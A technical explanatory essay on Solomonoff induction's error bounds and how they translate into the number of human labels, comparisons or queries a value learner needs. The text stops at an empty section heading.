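# Solomonoff mistake bounds and the amount of feedback a value learner needs

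## What does Solomonoff's error bound say?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published in 1964. In 1978 he proved its central theorem, that the total error of a learner following the theory is at most proportional to the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process behind its data. This limit does not grow with the amount of data.

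Solomonoff's theorem doesn't restrict what the data are about, so they can be human judgements, such as verdicts on whether an action was acceptable, choices between two options, or answers to questions. A value learner is a system that infers an objective or a standard of acceptable action from such feedback and then acts on it. The theorem seems to answer how many errors a value learner makes before it has learned what people want, and how much feedback it needs to learn this. Whether it does depends on exactly what the theorem counts and assumes.

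### Sequences, hypotheses and weights

In sequence prediction, data arrive one symbol at a time, and the learner predicts each symbol before seeing it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that any problem of inductive inference can be put in this form. For example, sorting cases into acceptable and unacceptable becomes sequence prediction if each case is followed by its label and the learner has to predict only the labels.

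A hypothesis is a candidate rule for the whole sequence that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given any history. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair assigns heads a probability of one half, whatever came before. A hypothesis can also be deterministic, such as one that a deck of cards is in a particular order, which assigns probability 1 to a single next card after any run of cards. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight $w$, which is its share of the learner's belief. These weights add up to at most 1. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero however well it fits the data. The theory therefore assumes realizability, which means that the learner gives the true hypothesis a prior weight above zero.

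### The halving argument

The simplest form of the bound needs no probability theory. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives it for a learner that answers yes-or-no questions and is told after each answer whether it was right. Littlestone traces the idea to 1972 work by Barzdin and Freivald. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that agree with all the data so far. It predicts whatever the majority of them predict, then removes every hypothesis that got the answer wrong.

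Suppose a learner has eight deterministic hypotheses about which requests a supervisor will approve, each with weight 1/8. Here is one of the worst possible runs if the learner guesses "yes" whenever the remaining hypotheses are evenly split.

| Round | Hypotheses left | Predict yes / no | Learner's guess | Verdict | Mistakes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 / 4 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 / 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
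| 3 | 4 | 2 / 2 | yes | no | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 / 1 | yes | no | 3 |
| 5 onwards | 1 | all agree | correct | – | 3 |

The learner makes three mistakes in total, which equals $\log_2 8$. In round 2 the four remaining hypotheses agree, so the learner rules none of them out and makes no mistake. In other runs, the learner makes fewer mistakes. If the eight hypotheses first split five to three and the five are wrong, three remain. If those split two to one and the two are wrong, only the true hypothesis is left, after two mistakes.

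Unequal weights barely change the argument. The learner now predicts with the heavier side. Whenever it errs, the hypotheses behind the wrong prediction held at least half of the surviving weight, and all of them go. After $m$ mistakes, then, at most $2^{-m}$ of the original weight survives. The truth always survives, and it holds $w$. So $w \le 2^{-m}$, which is the same as

$$m \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

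If the truth has weight 1/8, the learner can make at most three mistakes. The limit is ten for a weight of 1/1024 and nineteen for a weight of one in a million. On some problems the learner makes far fewer mistakes than the limit. In Littlestone's example, each rule answers "yes" to exactly one case. With a million such rules the limit is nineteen mistakes, but the learner makes at most one, because it answers "no" until the single "yes" turns up, and then it knows the rule.

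### Weights from program lengths

Equal weights work for eight hypotheses but not for infinitely many, because equal positive weights would then add up to more than 1. Solomonoff based the weights on program length instead. The description length $K$ of a hypothesis, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. A universal prior gives the hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights add up to no more than 1 as long as no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Li and Teng (2026) use this fact, known as Kraft's inequality, to set up the same prior in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*.

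The list of hypotheses can now contain every rule that a program can express, and realizability requires only that some program, possibly a randomized one, generates the data. Substituting $w = 2^{-K}$ into the halving bound shows that the learner makes at most about $K$ mistakes, one per bit in the description of the true hypothesis. How many bits it would take to describe human values is a separate and difficult question.

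### The mixture bound in three steps

Halving has an obvious weakness. One mislabelled case strikes the truth off the list for good, and people do mislabel cases. The remedy is to let hypotheses allow for chance, and to lower the weight of a hypothesis that fits badly instead of deleting it. The Bayes mixture does this. Written $\xi$, it gives a string of data $x_{1:n}$ the weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses $\nu$ give it:

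$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n}).$$

The probability that $\xi$ assigns to the next symbol being $a$ is the ratio $\xi(x_{1:n}a)/\xi(x_{1:n})$. This is a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, with each hypothesis weighted in proportion to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far.

Hutter (2007) proves the bound in a few lines in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Suppose for now that the true process is deterministic and produces the sequence $\alpha$.

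1. The truth is one term in the sum above, and no term is negative. The mixture therefore gives any data at least $w$ times the probability that the truth gives them. The truth gives its own sequence probability 1, so $\xi(\alpha_{1:n}) \ge w$, for every $n$.
2. Take logarithms: $-\ln \xi(\alpha_{1:n}) \le \ln(1/w)$.
3. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the successive predictions, so its logarithm is a sum over time steps: $\sum_t -\ln \xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t}) \le \ln(1/w)$.

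For any probability $p$, $1-p$ is no larger than $-\ln p$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl[1 - \xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})\bigr] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w} \;\le\; K \ln 2 + \text{constant}.$$

The bracket is the probability that the mixture puts on wrong symbols in round $t$. For a sequence with $K = 100$, these probabilities sum to at most about 69.3 plus the constant over all rounds. Because the infinite sum is finite, the probabilities must shrink towards zero, so the mixture eventually predicts the sequence almost perfectly.

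In the table's run with eight hypotheses, the mixture gave the actual verdicts probabilities of 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/8, which equals $w$. The error probabilities sum to 1.5, below the bound of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$.

The mixture bound is 69.3, while halving allowed 100, because the mixture bound is on the expected number of errors of a learner that guesses at random, in proportion to the mixture's probabilities. A learner that always picks the more likely of two symbols errs only when the mixture gave the true one probability 1/2 or less. Each such error adds at least $\ln 2$ to the log loss, which totals at most $K\ln 2$, so this learner makes at most $K$ errors, the same bound as for halving.

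### When the truth involves chance

If the process itself is random, no learner can avoid errors, and a count of wrong guesses mostly measures bad luck. A better test is the one that suits a weather forecaster, an illustration in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*: the announced probability of rain should come close to the true probability. The proof needs a way of measuring that closeness, and the one that fits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For true probabilities $\mu$ and predicted probabilities $\xi$ it is

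$$D(\mu \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_a \mu(a) \ln \frac{\mu(a)}{\xi(a)},$$

the average, under the truth, of the logarithm of how much more probability the truth gave to what happened than the prediction did. It is zero only when the two agree. If rain has a true probability of 2/3 and the forecaster announces 1/2, the divergence is about 0.057.

With this measure the three steps go through almost word for word. The mixture gives the data at least $w$ times the probability that the truth gives them, so the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$, and neither does its average. The total then splits into the expected divergences of the single rounds. One more inequality finishes the job: with two possible symbols, twice the squared difference between the true and the predicted probability is at most the KL divergence. (For the forecaster, 0.0556 against 0.0566.) Therefore

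$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\bigl[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\bigr] \;\le\; \tfrac12 K \ln 2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the predicted and the true probability that symbol $t$ is a 1. This is Solomonoff's theorem of 1978, which he restated thirty years later (Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, 2008). Li and Teng add up the squared difference for both symbols, which counts the same gap twice, and so their version has no factor of one half.

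For $K = 100$ the bound is about 34.7, leaving the constant aside. This allows an expected total of about 3,470 rounds in which the learner's probability is off by 0.1, or 139 rounds in which it is off by 0.5. The guarantee also depends little on averaging over lucky and unlucky histories. Hutter's 2007 paper includes a sharper result for the Hellinger distance, a close relative of the squared difference that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the lifetime total of this distance exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by more than $c$ is at most $e^{-c/2}$, which is under one per cent for $c = 10$.

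Solomonoff also proves a version for pairs of questions and answers. The learner predicts only the answers. Its expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every answer, stays below $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is the length of the shortest rule that maps questions to answers. This variant is the closest to learning from human labels, because the learner need not model where the questions come from.

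### Errors in excess of an informed predictor

A limit on squared differences does not limit the number of errors. For example, an informed predictor, which knows the truth, might err in round $n$ with probability about $1/n^2$, while a learner errs with probability about $1/n$. The squared gaps have a finite sum, so Solomonoff's bound permits this. But the learner's expected number of errors grows without limit, even though the informed predictor's stays below two.

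Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, ruled this out. Let $E$ be the expected number of errors, up to some round, of an informed predictor that always picks the likelier symbol. Let $H$ be the total KL divergence up to the same round, which is at most $K \ln 2$ plus a constant. A learner that always picks the symbol likelier under the mixture then makes fewer than

$$E + H + \sqrt{4EH + H^2}$$

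errors. For $K = 100$, an informed predictor that makes 1,000 errors implies at most about 600 extra errors for the learner. At 100,000 errors the allowance for extras is about 5,300, or five per cent. The excess grows only with the square root of the unavoidable errors, so in a noisy world the cost of starting out ignorant becomes a vanishing share of the whole. When the truth is deterministic and $E = 0$, the formula gives $2H$, about 139 errors for $K = 100$, which is looser than the 100 that the halving argument already provides.

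Hutter illustrates the effect of noise with a betting game. A dealer uses a fixed rule to choose which of two dice to throw. One die comes up black two times in three, and the other comes up white two times in three. Each round costs 3 dollars and a correct guess pays 5. A player who knows the rule and always names the likelier colour is wrong a third of the time and gains 33 cents a round on average. A player who knows the rule but names each colour at random with its true probability is wrong four times in nine and loses 22 cents a round on average. A player who doesn't know the rule and bets on the likelier colour under the mixture can expect to be ahead after about $330 \ln 2 \cdot K$ rounds, where $K$ is the length of the rule in bits. That is about 229 rounds per bit, or some 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule. Without noise, the same player would make at most about 20 mistakes on a 20-bit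 rule.

### What the bound leaves open

None of these sums determines when the errors occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary who controls the order of the cases can repeat a single familiar case as often as he likes before introducing new ones. Solomonoff infers from his theorem that the error per symbol must fall faster than $1/n$. That holds for the average over a long run, but the error in any single late round can still be large. He raises the objection himself that if a system is asked about algebra until its errors are small, and then about linguistics, the small errors will surely not last. He answers that $k$ increases sharply, because a process that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that knows only algebra. The theorem still holds, but it can't be used to predict when the subject will change, and a learner with a perfect record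 in algebra may still make most of its errors after the change.

The count also treats trivial and terrible errors alike. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version of the bound for losses, which requires that no single loss exceed some maximum, rescaled to 1. In their example, a test puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. Missing a cancer is a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient is a loss of 0.01. Treating the patient is the better decision even though cancer is unlikely, because its expected loss is 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing. If a learner minimises expected loss in this way using the mixture, the square root of its total expected loss exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$. If the informed predictor loses nothing, the learner's total is at most $2 \ln(1/w)$, about 139 for $K = 100$. The bound would therefore allow about 139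 losses of the maximum size, which matters a great deal if some losses can't be repaired.

The value of $K$ depends on the choice of programming language. Solomonoff's invariance theorem, which the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* counts among the characteristic results of the field he founded, limits how much $K$ can change. Any program can run in a second language if it is preceded by an interpreter for the first, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the program. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the choice of language therefore shifts the bound only by a constant, and the learner succeeds in the long run even if the choice is terrible.

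The constants can be large, though. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, a hypothesis of 100 bits in one language may take 1,100 in the other, and the mixture bound rises from 69 to 762. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that a sufficiently poor choice of language makes the bound arbitrarily large. Solomonoff treated the freedom to choose a language as an advantage, because a researcher who knows something about the subject can build short names for useful concepts into the language, which lowers $k$ and the error. That is a fair reply, but it makes a good bound depend on someone having already put the right concepts into the language.

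### Can anyone run the predictor?

No program computes Solomonoff's predictions. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, another program can build a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, this program runs the predictor on the symbols so far and appends a symbol to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be incomputable. Solomonoff's predictor is computable only in the limit, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to each prediction, but nobody can tell how close the current one is.

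The error bound weakens when a predictor only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected log loss (the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probabilities it gives to what happens) exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits on data generated by the mixture itself. They have large language models in mind, since training on log loss makes these approximate mixtures at best. If the true environment has description length $K$, the predictor's total squared error can reach the order of $K + \eta\, 2^K$, and they prove that no better general bound exists. Their example uses an opening stretch of data to which the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$, and replaces the $\eta/q$ predictions after it with coin flips. This adds at most $\eta$ to the expected loss on the mixture's own data, because the opening hardly ever occurs there. But in an environment where the opening is certain,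 the predictor makes errors in all $\eta/q$ of those rounds. If $\eta$ is a millionth of a bit, the extra term, ignoring constant factors, is about 1 for an environment with a 20-bit description and about a million for one with a 40-bit description.

The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights. A trained model can therefore perform very well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. The guarantee for an approximate value learner depends on how much weight its training gave to the values in question.

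Sterkenburg is sceptical of the theory. The mixture succeeds because, as step 1 of the proof shows, it gives the data at least $w$ times the probability any of its hypotheses gives them. Simplicity plays no part in that step, so he doubts that the theorem justifies a preference for simple hypotheses. He is also troubled by the constant, because if one first picks the sequence and then compares two languages, the difference in description length "can be literally anything". Any approximation that a person can run loses the universal reliability the theory was meant to provide. In his view, advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor then amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it more useful to accept that every computable learner has some restrictive bias, and to think hard about which bias it should have.

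These objections challenge the claim to universality but don't affect the inequality. Sterkenburg himself proves a version that doesn't assume realizability. On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor on its list by at most $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is that predictor's weight. Realizability is needed only to conclude that the predictions approach the truth. If the truth is missing from the list, the mixture still does nearly as well as the best hypothesis on it, though that hypothesis may be poor. A designer who uses a finite list of computable hypotheses therefore has a predictor that a machine can run, at least in principle, and keeps the whole bound of $\ln(1/w)$, but loses any assurance that the truth is on the list.

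## How does a bound on mistakes become a number of labels?

The number of labels a learner needs depends on which decisions its supervisor checks and when, so a mistake bound alone doesn't determine it. In the halving argument, the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. A learner that makes at most 1,000 mistakes over a million decisions therefore still receives a million labels, all of which the supervisor has to supply.

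Suppose a value learner judges whether proposed actions are acceptable. In each round it gets a description of one action and its circumstances, and it gives a verdict. The learner is trying to match the judgement of a person, called the mentor. Assume for now that the mentor never mislabels a case, and that the mentor's standard is one of $2^K$ rules to which the learner gives equal weight, with $K = 1{,}000$. (Under a universal prior, a single rule with a 1,000-bit description starts with about the same weight.) This value of $K$ keeps the arithmetic easy, and most of the counts below grow in proportion to $K$.

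### Four feedback arrangements

The mentor can give one label per decision, after the learner has made it. The learner then makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. Because each label arrives after the learner has acted, whoever the action affects bears the consequences of any mistake.

The mentor could instead speak up only after a mistake. The halving argument still works, because it uses only the rounds that the learner got wrong, so the learner needs at most 1,000 corrections. Over a million decisions, that is at most one label per thousand decisions. But the learner has to take silence as approval, which is safe only if someone checks every decision, so the mentor writes fewer labels without having less to check. If the mentor overlooks a mistake, the learner keeps its wrong rule and can repeat the mistake indefinitely, so the limit of 1,000 covers only the mistakes that the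 mentor notices.

When a learner asks before it acts, the mentor has to answer each query, the learner has to wait for the answer, and nobody checks the other decisions. We then have to count both the queries and the mistakes the learner makes when it doesn't ask. A learner that asks whenever its surviving rules disagree makes no mistakes, but it may have to ask far more than $K$ times.

Finally, the mentor can label a fixed training set, after which the learner picks a rule that fits the labels and acts on it with no further feedback. This caps the mentor's work in advance. But it also removes the lifetime limit on mistakes, because a learner that has stopped learning keeps making the same errors at the same rate for as long as it runs.

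### How much information does an answer carry?

A series of $m$ yes-or-no answers has at most $2^m$ possible outcomes, and the learner can't distinguish two rules that lead to the same series. So it needs at least $K$ answers to single out one of $2^K$ rules. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, uses this minimum as the benchmark for any method of choosing questions. For $K = 1{,}000$, the minimum is 1,000 answers, which is enough only if every question splits the remaining rules in half.

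The limit applies to answers, not to corrections. In Littlestone's example of a million rules that each answer "yes" to a different single case, one correction identifies the right rule, so it is worth about 20 bits. That correction comes after a long run of checked decisions that needed no correction and gave the learner almost no information, so the average over all the checked decisions is far below one bit.

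Wrong answers lower the yield. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it carries at most

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p = 1/4$ this is 0.19 bit, so the learner needs about $5.3K$ answers, or 5,300 for a 1,000-bit rule. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give methods that reach $K/I(p)$, up to smaller terms, when the candidates form an ordered list or a network. For ordered lists, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) has a matching proof that no method can do substantially better. The search methods work like the Bayes mixture, lowering a candidate's weight when an answer goes against it.

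The obvious alternative is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. By Nowak's bound for this method, a learner with 1,000 questions and a mentor who is wrong a quarter of the time should ask each question 185 times to be 99 per cent sure of getting every majority right. That comes to 185,000 answers, 35 times as many as the weighting method needs.

A quarter may be too low an estimate of how often people mislabel. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6 per cent of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP, which are all public preference datasets. At these rates, the formula gives about 1.3, 28 and 700 answers per bit, so the same 1,000-bit rule would take about 1,300 answers of HelpSteer's quality and 700,000 of SHP's. Any such estimate needs its own standard for what the right label would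 have been, so the highest rates may partly reflect honest disagreement.

Errors also cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to the same paper, whereas the formula assumes they fall at random. Clustering can help a learner that knows where the clusters are. If half of the labels are perfect and the other half are coin tosses, a quarter of all labels are wrong, but a learner that can tell the halves apart gets an average of 0.5 bit per label instead of 0.19. However, the coin tosses may fall on exactly the cases that matter.

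Errors that lean in one direction are worse, because if most annotators make the same error, repeating a question only makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found such a lean in two datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

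### Why questions seldom halve the list

When the rules have a natural order, the learner can find a question that halves the set of remaining rules. For example, a learner that has to find the highest dose a doctor would approve can always ask about the middle of the remaining range. Most sets of rules have no such order. In Nowak's example, each rule divides a space in two with a flat boundary, and there may be no point on which half of the rules answer "yes". In the extreme case of Littlestone's million rules, a "no" to any question removes only one rule, so the learner may need 999,999 questions to find the right one, even though it would make at most one mistake if it guessed the answers instead.

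Uneven splits raise the number of labels needed, even with a perfect mentor. If 99 per cent of the surviving weight is on "acceptable", the answer carries 0.08 bit on average. A learner that gets labels on ordinary cases as they arise will often be in this position, because most ordinary actions are fine. At that rate, learning a 1,000-bit rule takes at least 12,400 labels.

Nowak proves that a learner can stay close to the ideal if two conditions hold. It must be possible to move from any question to any other in small steps, with at most $k$ rules changing their answers at each step. There must also be a mix of questions to which every rule answers "yes" and "no" about equally often. A number $c$ measures how far the best mix falls short, from 0 when every rule is perfectly balanced to nearly 1 when some rule almost always gives the same answer. A learner that always picks the most even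 split available then needs at most

$$\frac{K}{\log_2(1/\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{1+c}{2},\ \frac{k+1}{k+2}\right\}$$

questions, rounded up. With $c = 0$ and $k = 1$ this is 1,710 for a 1,000-bit rule, and with $c = 0.9$ it is about 13,500. For Littlestone's rules $c$ is so close to 1 that the guarantee is useless.

All of this assumes the learner can compare every surviving rule on every possible question. No machine can list $2^{1000}$ rules, so in practice a learner has to estimate which questions are informative.

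### From a training set to an error rate

The cases in a training set come at random from some source rather than being chosen by the learner, and the aim is a low error rate on new cases from the same source. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) derives the number of labels as follows. A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases.

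1. A bad rule fits one random label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It fits $m$ independent labels with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. There are at most $2^K$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is at most $2^K e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

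With that many labels, any rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $K = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 70,000 labels. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million adds only about 900 labels, but lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in a million raises the total to about 700 million.

The division by $\varepsilon$ comes from waiting for errors to appear. A rule that is wrong on one case in a hundred takes about a hundred random cases, on average, to produce an error. A mentor who knew where the learner's remaining rules disagreed could pick those cases directly.

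The mistake bound also leads to almost the same number. If the randomised mixture learner runs on $T$ random labelled cases, its expected errors add up to at most $K \ln 2$, about 693, so its average chance of error per round is at most $693/T$. If the learner is then frozen at a randomly chosen round, its expected error rate on a new case is also at most $693/T$, which is 1 per cent for $T = 69{,}300$. This argument guarantees a low error rate only on average, while the formula above includes an extra $\ln(1/\delta)$ to guarantee one with high probability.

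A frozen learner with a 1 per cent error rate can make about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, ten times the limit of 1,000 for a learner that gets a label every time. The two limits are equal at 100,000 decisions, after which the frozen learner's limit keeps growing. Its error rate also holds only while new cases resemble the training cases. Even with enough labels, a computer may not be able to find a rule that fits them. Goldberg and colleagues point out that for very expressive kinds of rule, such as arbitrary circuits of moderate size, widely believed conjectures in cryptography imply that no efficient learner exists.

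### When the answer is a probability

Some questions about values have no single right answer, so the learner has to estimate a proportion, such as the share of people who would approve. This takes many more observations than learning a single answer. For example, it takes on the order of $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from a fair one.

The same square appears in the general bound. For a random source with a description of $s$ bits, Goldberg and colleagues show that Solomonoff's predictor is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in most rounds once the number of observations is well above $s/\varepsilon^2$. Limiting the less accurate rounds to a fraction $\delta$ of the total takes on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations. Solomonoff's theorem gives the constant for yes-or-no data. For $s = 1{,}000$, the squared gaps add up to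 at most 347 in expectation, so the predictor is off by more than 0.01 in at most 3.47 million rounds in expectation. By this bound, the expected share of such rounds is at most 1 per cent after 347 million rounds, compared with 70,000 rounds for a fixed right answer.

That count is still for a predictor that no program can compute. The survey also covers an efficient version, which needs on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ single-bit observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the same settings, that is $10^{25}$. The efficient version also assumes that a program can efficiently estimate how compressible a string is, an ability that would break most modern cryptography.

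### Verdicts, comparisons and demonstrations

A label can carry at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A verdict carries at most one bit. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a number from 1 to 10 and a comparison as having three possible outcomes (the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal), so a rating carries at most 3.3 bits and a comparison at most 1.6. A demonstration of 100 steps with four possible actions at each step could carry up to 200 bits. A label carries the maximum only if the learner considered every answer equally likely beforehand. For example, someone who demonstrates how to walk down a long corridor repeats one action a hundred times, and the learner gains little information after the first few steps.

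Comparisons often give far less information than the ceiling allows because people don't look closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the difference in value between two options by an attention factor $\beta$. The product is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is small, the information in a label is proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples the number of labels needed.

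Xing tests the model on an existing set of 31,854 choices by 25 people, who picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A label carried 0.33 bit about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bit about how much closer it was. At those rates, the learner needs three labels for one bit about which option is better and ten thousand for one bit about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bit about the size, 350 times as much as the labels, because people decide faster when the difference is large. Judging angles is a simple task with a definite answer, so labels and response times probably carry less information when people make judgements about values.

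If people pick the better option only 55 per cent of the time, each label carries at most 0.007 bit, and a 1,000-bit rule needs about 138,000 labels. A 55–45 split can mean that two options are nearly equal in value, or that one is much better and the reason is hard to see. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Making the comparison easier to judge does help, but choosing questions cleverly can't make up for a lack of attention, because Xing's lower bound also covers learners that choose each question based on earlier answers.

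A comparison can rank any two courses of action, whereas a demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point, and a correction has the same restriction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) therefore concludes that the full set of comparisons leaves less doubt about the objective than demonstrations or corrections do. But the full set for a thousand courses of action contains 499,500 pairs, and even a perfectly efficient sorting method needs at least 8,530 error-free comparisons to rank them all. The result therefore doesn't imply that one comparison is worth more than one demonstration. In a grid-world experiment, *MAVRL* (2026) allots 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 signals to stop and a single demonstration. The experimenters chose these budgets rather than measuring them,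 but they fit the idea that a demonstration contains much more information than a comparison.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a dataset of 40,476 comparisons by human annotators. By the training-set formula, if every label were correct, that would be enough to guarantee an error rate of 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, for rules of up to about 577 bits. The annotators agree with each other unusually well, partly because the dataset's makers filtered out the samples with the most disagreement, which are presumably the hard cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses 26 million curated pairs, but language models under human guidance supplied many of the labels. Even if all the labels were correct, they would guarantee an error rate of one in a million only for rules of up to 31 bits.

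### Asking only when it matters

A learner can save labels by asking only about cases where it might be wrong, which is called selective sampling. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds for this method that allow for a mentor who makes mistakes and for cases that arrive in any order. The learner keeps track of which models remain plausible given the answers so far. On each new case, it acts on its own if its preferred model favours the best answer over the next best by more than the remaining uncertainty, and asks the mentor otherwise.

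The bounds depend on the mentor's margin, the gap between the probabilities of the mentor's most likely and second most likely answers. A mentor who is wrong a quarter of the time on yes-or-no questions has a margin of 0.5. If the margin is at least $\gamma$ on every case and there are $2^K$ models, then, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{excess errors} \lesssim \frac{K\ln 2}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim \frac{K \ln 2}{\gamma^2}\, d.$$

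For $K = 1{,}000$ and a margin of 0.5, that is about 1,400 more errors than a learner that knows the right model would make, and about $2{,}800\,d$ queries. Neither number grows with the number of decisions, except perhaps logarithmically.

The factor $d$ is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of cases such that, for every case on the list, some model is close to the truth on all the earlier cases and far from it on this one. If the models are weighted sums of 20 features, $d$ is around 20 and the learner asks roughly 55,000 questions. But for an arbitrary finite set of models, $d$ can be as large as the number of models minus one. If it is that large for a set of $2^{1000}$ models, the bound is useless and the learner may ask about every decision.

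Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some sets of $\sqrt{T}$ models, any learner that makes fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ queries in $T$ rounds can expect at least $\sqrt{T}$ excess errors on some problem. Over a million decisions, a learner choosing among only 1,000 models (10 bits) may therefore have to make 1,000 queries or expect 1,000 excess errors. With a correct label on every decision, the halving learner would make at most 10 mistakes. The hard cases resemble Littlestone's rules in that each false model differs from the true one in a different place, so a learner has to query there to rule it out.

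The same method extends to imitation learning, where the learner acts in episodes of $H$ steps and can ask an expert what to do in the situation it has reached. The query bound is now of order

$$\frac{H}{\gamma^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H} d_h \ln N_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of models for step $h$ and $d_h$ their eluder dimension. Take episodes of ten steps, with a 100-bit rule over five features for each step, so that the whole policy again has 1,000 bits. With a margin of 0.5 the bound is about 140,000 queries. DAgger, an older method that asks at every step, would pass this number after 14,000 episodes, though the hidden constants could shift the comparison a good deal.

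The expert needs a clear margin only in situations that the intended policy would reach, which is a realistic condition. For example, a human driver usually knows what to do on a familiar road but may have no clear answer in an emergency that only a bad driver would get into.

If the expert makes mistakes, learning from recorded demonstrations can be much worse than asking the expert questions. Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem with $H$ steps in which any learner that only watches needs on the order of $2^H$ recordings, even though the expert favours the right action by a clear margin throughout. That is about a million recordings for 20 steps and $10^{15}$ for 50. A recording includes only the situations the expert's actions led to, mistakes included, so the ones that matter may rarely appear, whereas an interactive learner can go to those situations and ask the expert what to do.

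They also tested a simplified version of their algorithm on Cart Pole, a standard control problem in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. With one expert, it took longer than DAgger to reach top performance but made far fewer queries to the expert. The test was small, with four input numbers, two actions and a neural network with four hidden units. The exact algorithm is practical only for simple classes of models, because it must search all the models that remain plausible.

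### The arrangements for a 1,000-bit rule

The table assumes a million decisions after any initial training or questioning. Unless it says otherwise, the mentor's labels are always right.

| Arrangement | Labels | Mistakes | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on every decision | 1,000,000 | at most 1,000 | label every decision |
| Correction after each mistake | at most 1,000 | at most 1,000 | check every decision |
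| Queries before acting, each halving the list | 1,000 | none | answer the queries |
| The same, with a quarter of answers wrong | about 5,300 | none, if the search finds the right rule | answer the queries |
| Queries on cases as they arrive, a quarter of answers wrong (Sekhari and colleagues) | order of 2,800 × eluder dimension, at most 1,000,000 | order of 1,400 in excess of an informed learner's | answer the queries |
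| Training set, error rate 1 per cent | about 70,000 | up to about 10,000 | label in advance, then nothing |
| Training set, error rate one in a million | about 700 million | about 1 | label in advance, then nothing |

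## Which errors does the bound count, and are they errors about values?

Solomonoff's mixture bound covers errors on every symbol the learner receives, and most of those symbols aren't labels. It measures errors against whatever process produced the data, which with human feedback includes people's mistakes. The counts so far were based on a simpler case, in which the learner has to predict only the labels and the labels record what the mentor really wants.

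### A simple rule in a complex stream

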